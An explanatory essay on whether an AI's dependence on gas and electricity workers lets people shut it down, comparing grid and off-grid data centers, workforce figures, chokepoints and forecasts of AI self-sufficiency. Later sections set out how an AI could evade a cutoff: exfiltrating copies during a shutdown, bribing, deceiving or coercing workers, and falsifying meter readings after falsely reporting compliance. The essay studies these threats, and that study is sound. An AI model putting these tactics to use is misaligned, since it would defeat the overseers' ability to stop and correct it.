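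Power generation had 919,000 jobs, according to MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew*. Gas production had 252,600 in 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *2025 United States Energy & Employment Report*. NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year* reports that natural gas jobs fell 4% in 2025, which would leave about 242,000.

These totals include builders, equipment makers and consultants. A narrower count covers only the companies that run the equipment:

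- **Gas extraction** employed 138,100 people in 2024.
- **Pipelines** employed 57,800 in 2025, but that figure includes crude oil pipelines.
- **Local gas utilities** employed the equivalent of about 114,000 full-time workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Utilities* gives 237.8 million hours for 2025, and a full-time year is 2,080 hours.
- **Electric utilities** employed about 340,000 people to run transmission and distribution. The Department of Energy counts 457,000 at gas and electric utilities together, and the gas utilities account for about 114,000 of them.
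- **Utility power generation** employed 192,000.

### Jobs per gigawatt

The two systems deliver different kinds of energy, so a fair comparison has to convert the gas into the electricity it could generate:

**jobs per gigawatt = jobs ÷ average supply in gigawatts**

Record US gas output of 108 Bcf/d would fuel about 550 one-gigawatt plants with efficient engines. US power plants generate about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 500 GW. Most of the gas goes to heating, industry, exports and existing power plants, so the 550 GW figure is only for comparing the size of the gas supply with that of the grid.

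| Part of the system | All jobs | Per gigawatt | Jobs at the companies that run it | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas production | 242,000 | 440 | 138,000 in extraction | 250 |
| Gas transmission and distribution | 260,000 | 470 | Up to 58,000 at pipelines; 114,000 at local utilities | Up to 105; 210 |
| Power generation | 919,000 | 1,840 | 192,000 | 380 |
| Electricity transmission and distribution | 900,000 | 1,800 | 340,000 | 680 |

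On the narrower count, a gigawatt from the grid takes about 1,060 people at power plants and electric utilities, not counting anyone who supplies the fuel. A gigawatt from an off-grid gas plant takes about 355 people in extraction and pipelines and an estimated 40–100 at the plant itself, or about 400–450 in total.

Most of the difference in labor between grid power and off-grid gas comes from the 680 people per gigawatt who run transmission and distribution. A data center that needed none of them would still need about 380 people at power plants and, since gas fuels about two fifths of US electricity, about 140 more to supply those plants with gas. That makes 520, not far above the off-grid figure. So the claim that gas needs much less labor depends on how many transmission and distribution workers a data center uses.

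### Why the totals mislead

A large data center usually connects to the grid at high voltage, so it needs the big transmission lines but not the local wires that run along streets. Similarly, it can get gas from a transmission pipeline without using the local distribution network. The Department of Energy's *Natural Gas Distribution* lists 305,000 miles of transmission pipelines in the US and 2.2 million miles of distribution pipe in utility service areas. Most of the people who maintain the distribution pipe serve homes and shops. A campus with a lateral from a transmission pipeline could still receive all its gas if all 114,000 gas utility workers stopped working.

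Construction further distorts the totals, accounting for 555,000 of the 1,492,000 jobs in moving and storing energy, more than any other industry. Builders matter for an AI's expansion, but an existing line can carry power for years without them. The survey also counts anyone who spends even part of their time on energy work, such as an engineer or accountant with one utility client.

Two government counts of power generation jobs differ widely because the larger one, 919,000, also includes people who install solar panels or build turbines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 161,100 jobs at private companies whose main business is generating electricity, about a sixth of the larger figure.

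The survey can also make the gas workforce look too small. Some gas comes from oil wells, especially in West Texas, and the survey counts many of the people who run those wells under petroleum, which had 548,500 jobs in 2024. A campus in the Permian Basin could therefore depend on workers who do not appear in the gas figures.

One campus needs only a small part of either workforce. The earlier estimates for the power plant, compressor stations, processing plant and pipeline control room add up to roughly 70–190 people for a one-gigawatt site, plus those who look after the wells.

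The national figures suggest that the estimate of 40–100 people at the power plant might be low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 74,900 jobs in fossil fuel generation, which supplies a little under three fifths of US electricity. That is about 260 jobs per gigawatt. Coal plants raise this average because they need crews to handle coal and ash, and some gas plants raise it because they keep a full staff but run only part of the time. An engine plant that runs all year should need fewer people, but the gap is wide enough to leave some doubt about the estimate.

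### Fewer workers for the same energy

Both systems need less labor than they used to. Fossil fuel power plants employed 116,300 people in January 2000. That number has since fallen by 36%, although the plants generate nearly as much electricity as before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes much of the decline to coal plants closing and gas plants becoming more efficient.

Gas production shows a similar pattern over a shorter time, with jobs falling 4% in a year of record output. The Department of Energy's report, as quoted by NOTUS, lists AI and automation among the reasons the industry needs fewer workers. If that continues, an AI will depend less on gas crews without doing anything to reduce that dependence.

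The workers who remain are hard to replace. In the department's 2024 survey, more than 90% of employers that repair and maintain onshore gas equipment had some difficulty hiring. MyChesCo reports that data centers now compete with energy companies for electricians and repair workers. An AI company can offer higher pay than most, but if workers at a gas plant suddenly walked out, it would have to look for replacements with skills that are already scarce.

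### Who owns the pipelines and runs the grid

Gas pipelines have many owners, but a few large companies carry most of the gas. The Energy Information Administration's *About U.S. Natural Gas Pipelines* (2007) counts more than 210 pipeline systems and 1,400 compressor stations. The 30 largest companies owned about 77% of the interstate mileage and 83% of the interstate capacity. Their capacity averaged about 4 Bcf/d each, enough for around 20 one-gigawatt plants.

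These figures are almost 20 years old, and mergers have since put several of the biggest systems under common ownership. Kinder Morgan now says that its pipelines carry about 40% of the gas the country uses, and Williams says that it handles about a third. The shares overlap because gas often travels through more than one company's pipes. In 2005, pipelines reported moving 48 trillion cubic feet, about twice what the country consumed that year. When gas passes through several companies' pipes in turn, each company could interrupt the flow, so adding a second company does not necessarily add a second source of supply.

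The electricity grid has more owners than gas pipelines do, but fewer operators. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities and more than 12,000 large power plants, but only 60 to 70 organizations balance generation and demand, each within its own area. Seven large regional operators, including PJM and ERCOT, cover about two thirds of the country's demand. A decision in PJM's control room can affect 67 million people, probably more than any single gas controller could affect.

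The number of organizations that control energy supply nationally matters most to someone who wants to stop many data centers at once. The regional grid operators could coordinate a shutdown more easily than 30 pipeline companies, and far more easily than the owners of roughly half a million gas wells. But data centers with their own gas plants would keep running, and most others would run until their backup fuel ran out.

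### Concentration at one site

The national market shares hardly matter for a single campus. The Energy Information Administration counted more than 11,000 points where pipelines deliver gas to customers, and an off-grid campus may depend on just one. Project Jupiter in New Mexico, for example, would need nearly all the capacity of one planned 17-mile pipeline. If the pipeline's owner closed a valve, the campus could not get gas from the other 200 pipeline systems instead.

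A campus's location determines whether there is a second chokepoint farther upstream. In 2007, four major pipelines reached New York City and five reached Chicago. Southern Delaware had only one. Vermont also had only one, which drew all its gas from Canada and had no link to any other US system. A second lateral would therefore protect a campus near Chicago much better than one in southern Delaware.

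A grid-connected campus has a similar weak point at its substation, where equipment lowers the voltage of the incoming power. Several transmission lines may lead there, which protects the site if a storm brings one down. But the lines often belong to the same utility, whose staff can open the breakers and disconnect the whole campus. Switching to a different electricity supplier would not prevent this, because the power would still arrive over the same lines.

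About the same number of outside organizations could therefore stop the power at either kind of site. At a grid-connected site, the utility and the grid operator could stop it. At an off-grid site with one lateral, the power contractor that runs the plant and one or two pipeline companies could stop it. A gas producer could do so only if the site could not quickly buy gas from anyone else.

### Saudi Arabia's single supplier

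In some countries, one organization controls almost every step of the gas supply. Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, is the only supplier of natural gas in Saudi Arabia. It produces and processes the gas and runs the main pipeline network. The state also owns most of the Saudi Electricity Company, which dominates the power grid. A data center there would depend on the Saudi state whether it used the grid or its own gas-fired power plant.

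Where a single company produces the gas, the government could stop a data center very quickly by instructing that company to cut the supply, because the data center would have no other producer to turn to. An American official might have to deal with a pipeline company, a power contractor and a court.

The Saudi government controls the country's gas supply, so no independent company could stop the gas if the government wanted the computers to keep running. The government also has a stake in the computers, because its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in 2025 to build large data centers. In the United States, a pipeline company and an AI developer usually have different owners, and either could stop a site without the other's agreement.

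### What changes when a data center leaves the grid

A grid-connected AI already depends on gas workers. Gas has been the most used fuel for US electricity since 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. With gas supplying two fifths of grid electricity, a one-gigawatt data center on the grid draws an average of 400 MW from gas plants, which burn roughly 70–80 million cubic feet of gas a day to generate it. The same data center running off-grid on on-site gas plants would need about 200 million cubic feet a day.

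Those numbers may overstate the change. Nuclear, wind and solar plants already run whenever they can, so when a new data center joins the grid, gas plants often supply much of the extra power. In that case, the data center depends on the same gas crews either way, and going off-grid mainly removes the utility and the grid operator as intermediaries.

An off-grid gas campus also can't draw on other kinds of power plants. If gas stopped flowing across the country, the grid would lose about two fifths of its annual output, and more at times of peak demand. Blackouts would be severe, but a grid-connected data center with high enough priority could still get power from other plants. An off-grid gas campus would have no power once its stored fuel ran out.

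The grid's other sources depend on different workers, and some can go much longer without a delivery. A nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, and many coal plants keep enough coal for weeks or months. Wind and solar farms need no fuel. Coal is the most labor-intensive of the fuels to produce. The department counted 44,700 coal mining jobs in 2024, when coal supplied about a sixth of US electricity. That is around 540 miners per gigawatt, about twice the figure for gas extraction, although some of the coal is exported.

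Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary argue in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* that developers should use the grid because it is cleaner and more affordable, and can be fast enough. If developers took that advice, a utility would regain the ability to cut power to their computers by opening a breaker, but the computers could also draw on thousands of other power plants if one supplier failed.

### How the gas system depends on the grid

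A campus that goes off-grid still depends on grid workers, because the gas system needs electricity too. About one compressor station in ten uses electric motors, and many processing plants and wells also run on grid power. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts caused more than a fifth of the loss in gas production.

A failure in either system can therefore spread to the other. A gas shortage stops power plants, and the resulting blackouts stop more gas equipment. Restarting is difficult because some power plants need gas to generate electricity, while some gas equipment needs electricity to deliver gas. An off-grid campus would also be affected if its gas passed through an electric compressor on the way or came from a plant that used grid power.

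A grid failure could also temporarily improve the campus's gas supply. Power plants burn around 40% of the gas used in the US. If the grid collapsed, most of those plants would stop, leaving more gas in the pipelines for customers still operating. A campus on a pipeline route with only gas-driven compressors might have easier supply for several days while the cities around it had no power.

### How long the grid would run without people

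The grid would probably fail sooner than a well-supplied gas campus. This estimate is based on how grids work, because nobody has tested it on a large grid. Automatic controls adjust power plants every few seconds to match demand, but they can use only plants that are already running. People decide, usually a day ahead, which others to start. If nobody started extra plants before a large evening peak, demand could exceed supply on the first day.

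Automatic relays would then disconnect blocks of customers, which could keep parts of the grid running. But power lines and plants that shut down because of serious faults would stay out of service, and the remaining ones would carry more of the load. Coal plants would stop early, since crews have to keep coal and ash moving. There can be very little time to act. During the February 2021 freeze, ERCOT's operators had only minutes to prevent a possible statewide blackout. The grid might last a few days in mild weather with plenty of plants running, but only hours on a hot afternoon or during a storm.

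The generators at an off-grid campus could probably carry the full load for one to three weeks, but an unbalanced pipeline or a stopped processing plant could cut off the gas sooner. Underground storage and falling demand from other customers would make up for some of the lost supply, so a reasonable estimate is that the gas supply and generators together would power the campus for a few days to two weeks.

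### The two routes side by side

The comparison assumes one gigawatt of demand, with no on-site gas plant at the grid-connected site and no second gas supply at the off-grid one.

| | Grid-connected data center | Off-grid gas campus with one lateral |
|---|---|---|
| People needed, on national averages | About 1,060 at power plants and electric utilities, plus fuel suppliers | About 400–450, including 40–100 at its own plant |
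| Untended running time | Hours to a few days, then commonly one or two days of diesel | A few days to two weeks at full load |
| Outside organizations able to stop supply | Two: the utility and the grid operator | Two or three: the power contractor and one or two pipeline companies |
| How selective a stop is | Very selective at the site's substation; cutting off a wider area affects homes | Very selective at the plant or lateral; closing a main line affects homes |
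| How easily the site can bypass it | Backup generators start at once, but a new grid connection can take years | Stored or trucked fuel can supply part of the load; a new lateral can take over a year |

### The case that gas is the tighter control

An off-grid campus depends on a single plant and a single fuel. If that plant's staff walked out, the whole campus would eventually shut down. A walkout at any one plant on the grid would hardly affect a data center, because thousands of other plants would still be running. Pipeline workers also have more influence over an off-grid campus, since a gas interruption would cut off all of its power but only part of the grid's.

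Backup power also supports this view. Grid-connected data centers usually have diesel generators, but an off-grid site may rely on spare gas generators for backup, so closing one valve could stop both the main supply and the reserve. Developers who want high reliability will probably add another source, but that costs money and takes time.

### The case that gas is the looser control

The gas supply would keep running without its workers for longer than the electricity grid would. If an AI only needed to survive for ten days while it found replacements, it would have a better chance at a campus with its own gas plant than on an unstaffed grid. It would also need fewer replacements. Finding 100 technicians or building 100 capable robots is hard, but keeping a regional grid working would take many thousands.

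Fuel is also easier to store and move than electricity. A campus that lost its pipeline lateral could run a tenth of its computers on about 25 truckloads of LNG a day. A site that lost its grid connection would soon need generators, which also require fuel.

Off-grid sites also have no grid operator, whose job includes cutting off customers in an emergency. Grid operators have staff on duty at all hours, and the law gives them clearer powers over large customers than it gives gas companies. An off-grid site relies instead on a power contractor whose income depends on keeping the computers on. Gas production workers may also find it harder to act together, because unions represent about 8% of them, compared with 12% of energy workers generally.

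If a single lateral pipeline supplies a known campus and the site stores little fuel, people can stop it by cutting off gas at least as effectively as by cutting off grid power. But needing gas gives an AI a weaker reason not to get rid of people than needing the grid does, because the AI would have fewer jobs to take over and more time to learn them.

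## Whether depending on gas workers gives people power over an AI

Today's AI systems need gas workers, and a few of them could shut down an off-grid campus within hours. This gives people power over a dangerous AI only if somebody recognizes the danger while the AI still runs on computers whose power supply people can cut off. An AI could escape this control by copying itself to other sites, probably long before robots could maintain its power supply.

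### The argument in five premises

The argument from dependence to leverage has five premises:

1. The AI needs gas workers to keep its computers running.
2. The workers, or people who can give them orders, would learn that the AI is dangerous.
3. They would agree to stop the gas.
4. The computers would stay off for as long as the danger lasted.
5. All this would happen before the AI could do without the workers.

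The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it can be weak even when each premise is likely. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 33% (0.8⁵). At 95% each, it would be 77%. Deterring an AI from killing everyone requires only the first premise, as long as the AI knows it is true.

### Does the AI need these workers?

An AI confined to an off-grid campus needs the gas workers, because the campus would probably lose full power within a few days to two weeks if everyone along the gas supply chain stopped work.

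An AI running at many sites does not depend on any one crew of gas workers. If it has copies at ten sites and people have an independent 90% chance of shutting down each one, the chance of stopping all ten is 35%. That chance would be higher if a single government order covered every site, and lower if some sites were in other countries. Gas workers also could not stop every copy by themselves, because most new data centers will probably still use the grid in 2030.

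Stopping some of the sites might still help. An AI that lost its largest campuses would have less computing power, so it would have to run fewer copies of itself or run them more slowly. That could give people time to find the other sites. Stopping the large sites would help less if a small version of the AI, running on a few ordinary servers, could do most of the damage.

### Would they learn of the danger?

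To gas workers, an AI campus is an ordinary paying customer. A compressor mechanic two states away may not know which data centers the pipeline supplies, and the gas flow doesn't show what the computers are doing. The AI company or the government would probably have to warn them if something were wrong with the AI.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organization RAND, describes four two-hour exercises on how officials might respond to a crisis of this kind. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials. The participants played the president's national security advisers in a scenario where a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

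At first, nobody knew who was responsible. Participants wanted to prepare for a military conflict if China had launched the attack, but to cooperate closely with China if a rogue AI had. They doubted that they could do both. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and had already spread around the world.

Participants also questioned whether the government could shut down so many systems. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, and they expected to need help from the companies that owned it. They identified some steps that would be worth taking no matter who was responsible, including isolating data centers that might be compromised. Officials might therefore order a gas cutoff at one campus before they were sure of the cause.

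The exercises provide limited evidence about such a cutoff. Smith and colleagues designed the scenario around a worldwide attack and chose the one-week delay themselves. A company could catch its own AI misbehaving at one site much sooner.

A gas meter could help in one situation, when an AI falsely confirms that it has obeyed the AI company's order to shut down a campus. If a one-gigawatt campus shut down, its plant's gas use should fall from about 200 million cubic feet per day to almost nothing, and a gas controller could see that it had not. To hide this, the AI would have to falsify the pipeline's readings as well. But the meter cannot reveal a dangerous AI at a campus that everyone expects to be running.

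### Would they agree to stop the gas?

Colonial Pipeline's staff shut down their own company's pipeline to protect it, but gas workers who stopped supplying an AI's power plant would be cutting off a paying customer, possibly in breach of a contract or the law. An AI might also pay or persuade the workers to keep the gas flowing, or deceive them.

A campus could easily afford large raises for the workers it depends on. Outside the gas fields, a one-gigawatt campus depends on roughly 70–190 people. If each earned $150,000, doubling the pay of all 190 would cost about $29 million a year. By Thomas's estimate, the campus earns about that much in a day. Even if the AI doesn't control the money, the campus's owner could offer the same raise to prevent a strike.

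AI Impacts replies that an AI would have to win over everyone it needs, which is much harder than winning over a small group it chooses. This reply is strong when the AI needs chip engineers and their suppliers around the world. It is weaker for electricity alone, because an AI powered by on-site gas needs fewer people.

To keep the gas flowing, the AI needs only enough cooperative workers to do each job, but one uncooperative worker at the right valve can cut off the supply. If each of 100 workers independently had a 1% chance of doing so, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would. But a colleague could reopen the valve, so a lasting stop needs the support of managers, police or most of the other workers.

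Deceiving gas workers would be easier for an AI than persuading them, because they need no special reason to keep doing their jobs. They maintain the main pipelines for everyone, including their own families, so the AI would only have to hide the danger. The difficulty that AI Impacts describes begins after a credible warning, when the workers have to decide whether to keep serving the campus.

People could also lose control of an AI in practice while still running the pipelines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, argues in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. For example, hospitals, banks and the armed forces might rely so heavily on an AI that officials would not dare to switch it off. The AI could also threaten people who tried.

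Defenders of the dependence argument can reply that such an AI would still need to keep its workers alive. That need does protect against extinction, but it would give the workers little say over anything else if they were too frightened to cut off the gas supply, or if everyone who could order them to do so had come to depend on the AI.

### Would the stop last?

Closing the gas lateral is not enough to shut down a campus with stored fuel or a grid connection. People would also have to lock the valve, turn back fuel trucks and open the grid breakers. Before restoring power, they would have to remove the AI from the site's data storage, because a power cut does not erase it.

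Copies elsewhere are harder to deal with. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer examined three options:

- **Nuclear explosions in space** would create electromagnetic pulses that might damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50–100 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, while the pulses could cripple the power grid that people need.
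- **Shutting down the internet** would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies, but would not remove them. It would also disrupt industrial controls and other essential services.
- **Specialized AI tools** could hunt for the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These tools do not exist yet, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable. The paper excludes power cuts at individual data centers because they are local, and attacks on power infrastructure because they seemed difficult to carry out on a global scale.

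Local power cuts could still be useful. Vermeer notes that when authorities can identify specific targets, less destructive options, such as cutting power to a group of data centers or a region, would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. Closing the gas lateral to one campus is narrower still and leaves the public grid running. It could work while the AI is at a few known sites. Once the AI has spread, many organizations would have to act together, and Vermeer recommends arranging this coordination before a crisis.

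### Could the AI manage without people by then?

RAND researchers concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it could carry on without human support. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes their 2025 study of how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change to kill everyone. They concluded that the AI would also need the goal of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plan. It would need to carry on without human support because some people would probably survive the first disaster, so it would have to keep working after society had begun to collapse.

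Vermeer's later paper on countering a rogue AI assumes that the AI can already survive without human maintainers. Gas workers could still close a valve in that case, but the AI might be able to reopen it or find power elsewhere. The paper's pessimistic conclusions therefore apply less to an AI that still needs people.

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss how long that need will last. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labor. Such systems would need to run everything from mines and chip factories to power plants.

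Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra thinks software is the main thing holding robots back. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, so better AI could make many existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and a robot that needs a factory repair every week is not worth buying. Lee expects it to take 10–20 years after a good prototype exists to produce the hundred million to a billion reliable robots needed to replace people.

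Lee bases this partly on how slowly some useful machines have spread. Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well six years before the debate, yet they are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, but the remaining 1% took far longer than many people expected. A company with much more capable AI might solve such problems faster, though.

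Lee suggests that if every semiconductor worker disappeared, everyone else might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Much of what the workers know about particular machines is not written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work. A sufficiently capable AI could also learn by trial and error.

Cotra also thinks an AI might do without conventional robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

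Cotra proposes a milestone before full AI self-sufficiency, when a thousand people doing unskilled physical work could sustain a population of AIs. They would wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them. Lee agrees that AI-directed workers could sustain such a society a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take tens of millions of them. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, for example, and still need a person there for the rest.

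Cotra's smaller number assumes that millions of robots do most of the work. Both think AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks it's important to track that number because once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain it.

An AI that aims only to survive for a few years already needs far fewer people. The debate is about sustaining a whole industrial economy, including chip production, but existing chips would last for years. During that time, an AI at one campus would mainly need power, cooling and spare parts. The 70–190 people who supply its power are few enough to bribe or coerce, even if Lee is right about full self-sufficiency. However, they could not keep working for long without food, tools and parts from the wider economy.

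### What unskilled workers could do with instructions

An AI could replace some gas technicians with unskilled workers well before it could replace them with robots. The ratings below are rough estimates based on how much each job relies on knowledge an AI could pass on through an earpiece and how much it relies on physical practice.

| Work | Who could do it under an AI's instructions |
|---|---|
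| Turn a valve, read a gauge, reset a stopped machine | Almost anyone, immediately |
| Change an engine's oil, filters and spark plugs | Most people, after a few days of practice |
| Replace a sensor or small pump | Someone used to working with tools |
| Drive an LNG tanker | A truck driver with extra training |
| Overhaul cylinder heads | A small team with lifting equipment and some experience |
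| Repair high-voltage equipment | An electrician, because a mistake could be fatal |
| Weld a high-pressure pipe | A trained welder |
| Drill and fracture a well | Mostly experienced crews |
| Repair a turbine's hot section | A specialist workshop |

If unskilled workers did all the minor services and half the repairs at a 500-engine power plant, and software ran the control room, the plant might need only 9–14 skilled repair workers. A new plant could also wait a couple of years before hiring overhaul crews.

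This would weaken a walkout. An untended plant would keep full power for one to three weeks, which might be long enough to hire local people and teach them the simpler work. But the new workers could also stop the plant, because anyone who can change a spark plug can press an emergency stop button.

Upstream work would be harder to replace in this way. A compressor station may be hours from the campus, so the AI would need people near each one, much as Lee describes at the mine. It would also need access to a pipeline company's property.

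### What robots can do so far

In the energy industry, robots mostly inspect equipment rather than repair it. Offshore Engineer's *ANYbotics Unleashes Four-Legged AI Robot for Oil and Gas Inspections* (2026) reported in October that the Swiss company ANYbotics had started delivering a robot for hazardous oil, gas and chemical sites. FieldCore's *Successful Test of Autonomous Robot at Power Plant in Israel* (2025) describes an earlier test of another ANYbotics robot. That robot took photographs and thermal images, recorded sounds, could detect gas leaks and changed its route when something blocked the way. Such a robot can do much of a technician's daily inspection round, but a person still has to repair the faults it finds.

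Chinese energy companies are using robots on a larger scale. State Grid, the country's main grid company, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for about $1 billion, according to eWeek's *China to Deploy Thousands of ‘Robot Dogs’ to Patrol, Inspect Power Grid* (2026). That is almost $120,000 per robot. About 5,000 of them have four legs, and the planned work includes some maintenance in remote or dangerous places.

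The other large grid company, China Southern Power Grid, is teaching humanoid robots to handle equipment. *New breed of humanoid robots trained to maintain China's power grid* describes a dozen robots that learn in a laboratory by copying engineers. The robots open control boxes, switch equipment on and off, and use insulated rods to check for electrical leakage. A company manager calls these "simple skills".

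The gas industry is beginning similar work. In November, Global Times' *Unitree ties up with oil giant, AI startup* (2026) reported that a subsidiary of China National Petroleum Corporation was forming a joint venture with the robot maker Unitree and an AI company. The venture's robots are meant to inspect oil and gas sites, refineries and storage facilities, and to respond to emergencies there. Emergency response could include closing valves or stopping leaks, which would bring robots closer to doing the work that gives technicians leverage.

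Humanoid robots may become common in other workplaces before they do at gas sites. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of them in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Gas sites have areas where gas could explode, and Metavert's *Humanoid Robots for Energy Infrastructure* lists several leading humanoid models that aren't certified for such areas. An AI might use uncertified robots anyway, but a spark could destroy equipment it needed.

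One power plant would need few robots if they could do the work. Minor services at a 500-engine plant take about 640 hours of labor a week. A robot working at half human speed for 20 hours a day would do the equivalent of 70 hours of human labor a week, so about nine robots could keep up. Producing hundreds of millions of robots may take decades, as Lee expects, but an AI could look after one plant's engines with a tiny fraction of that number.

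Reliability and skill are the harder problems. If each of the nine robots broke down once a week, somebody would have to repair more than one robot a day. AI Impacts says that even robots with hands as good as a person's would not automatically know how to do a particular job. But once one robot had learned to service an engine, its owner could copy the software to others of the same model, whereas each human technician has to learn the job separately.

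Governments could try to keep dangerous AI systems away from capable robots, but according to a RAND paper on combining the two technologies, there is no straightforward way to restrict risky combinations without hindering innovation.

### When stopping the gas would be too late

Stopping the gas might not restore human control if an AI had already copied itself elsewhere, secured enough robots or obedient workers to maintain its power supply, or gained influence over the people who could order a cutoff. Copying could be by far the fastest of these. At ten gigabits per second, a campus could send out a full copy of a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. AI companies can slow this down by limiting how much data leaves the site.

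A gas cutoff takes longer than that. If people sent a technician to close the lateral by hand, the generators and then the batteries could keep the computers running for four to six hours. An AI that noticed the falling gas pressure could use that time to copy itself, so people would need to disconnect the campus from the internet before they closed the valve. Plant operators could save about two hours by stopping the generators directly.

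Recognizing the danger could take much longer than any of these steps. In RAND's scenario, officials needed a week to learn that AI agents were responsible. That is roughly 30–40 times as long as the cutoff itself, so a faster valve would have saved almost no time.

An AI confined to one campus would take longer to stop depending on people, but people might not notice when it did. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation. At "adequacy", machines can produce at least some output without people. At "parity", removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output.

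Gas workers would lose their power over an AI's survival once the AI reached adequacy, the earliest stage. To reach it, the AI would need robots that could keep at least some generators running and some gas flowing indefinitely, even if the robots were slow and wasteful. A plant that runs untended for two weeks and then fails would not qualify. Cotra expects that once AI has automated AI research, reaching adequacy in the physical work behind AI, including power plants, will mainly require deploying the AI widely and building enough robots.

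Cotra also points out that companies would not hand over a job to machines that could barely do it. A gas plant might therefore keep all its technicians for years after robots became able to keep it running without them. The technicians could still shut the plant down, but the AI would no longer need them to stay.
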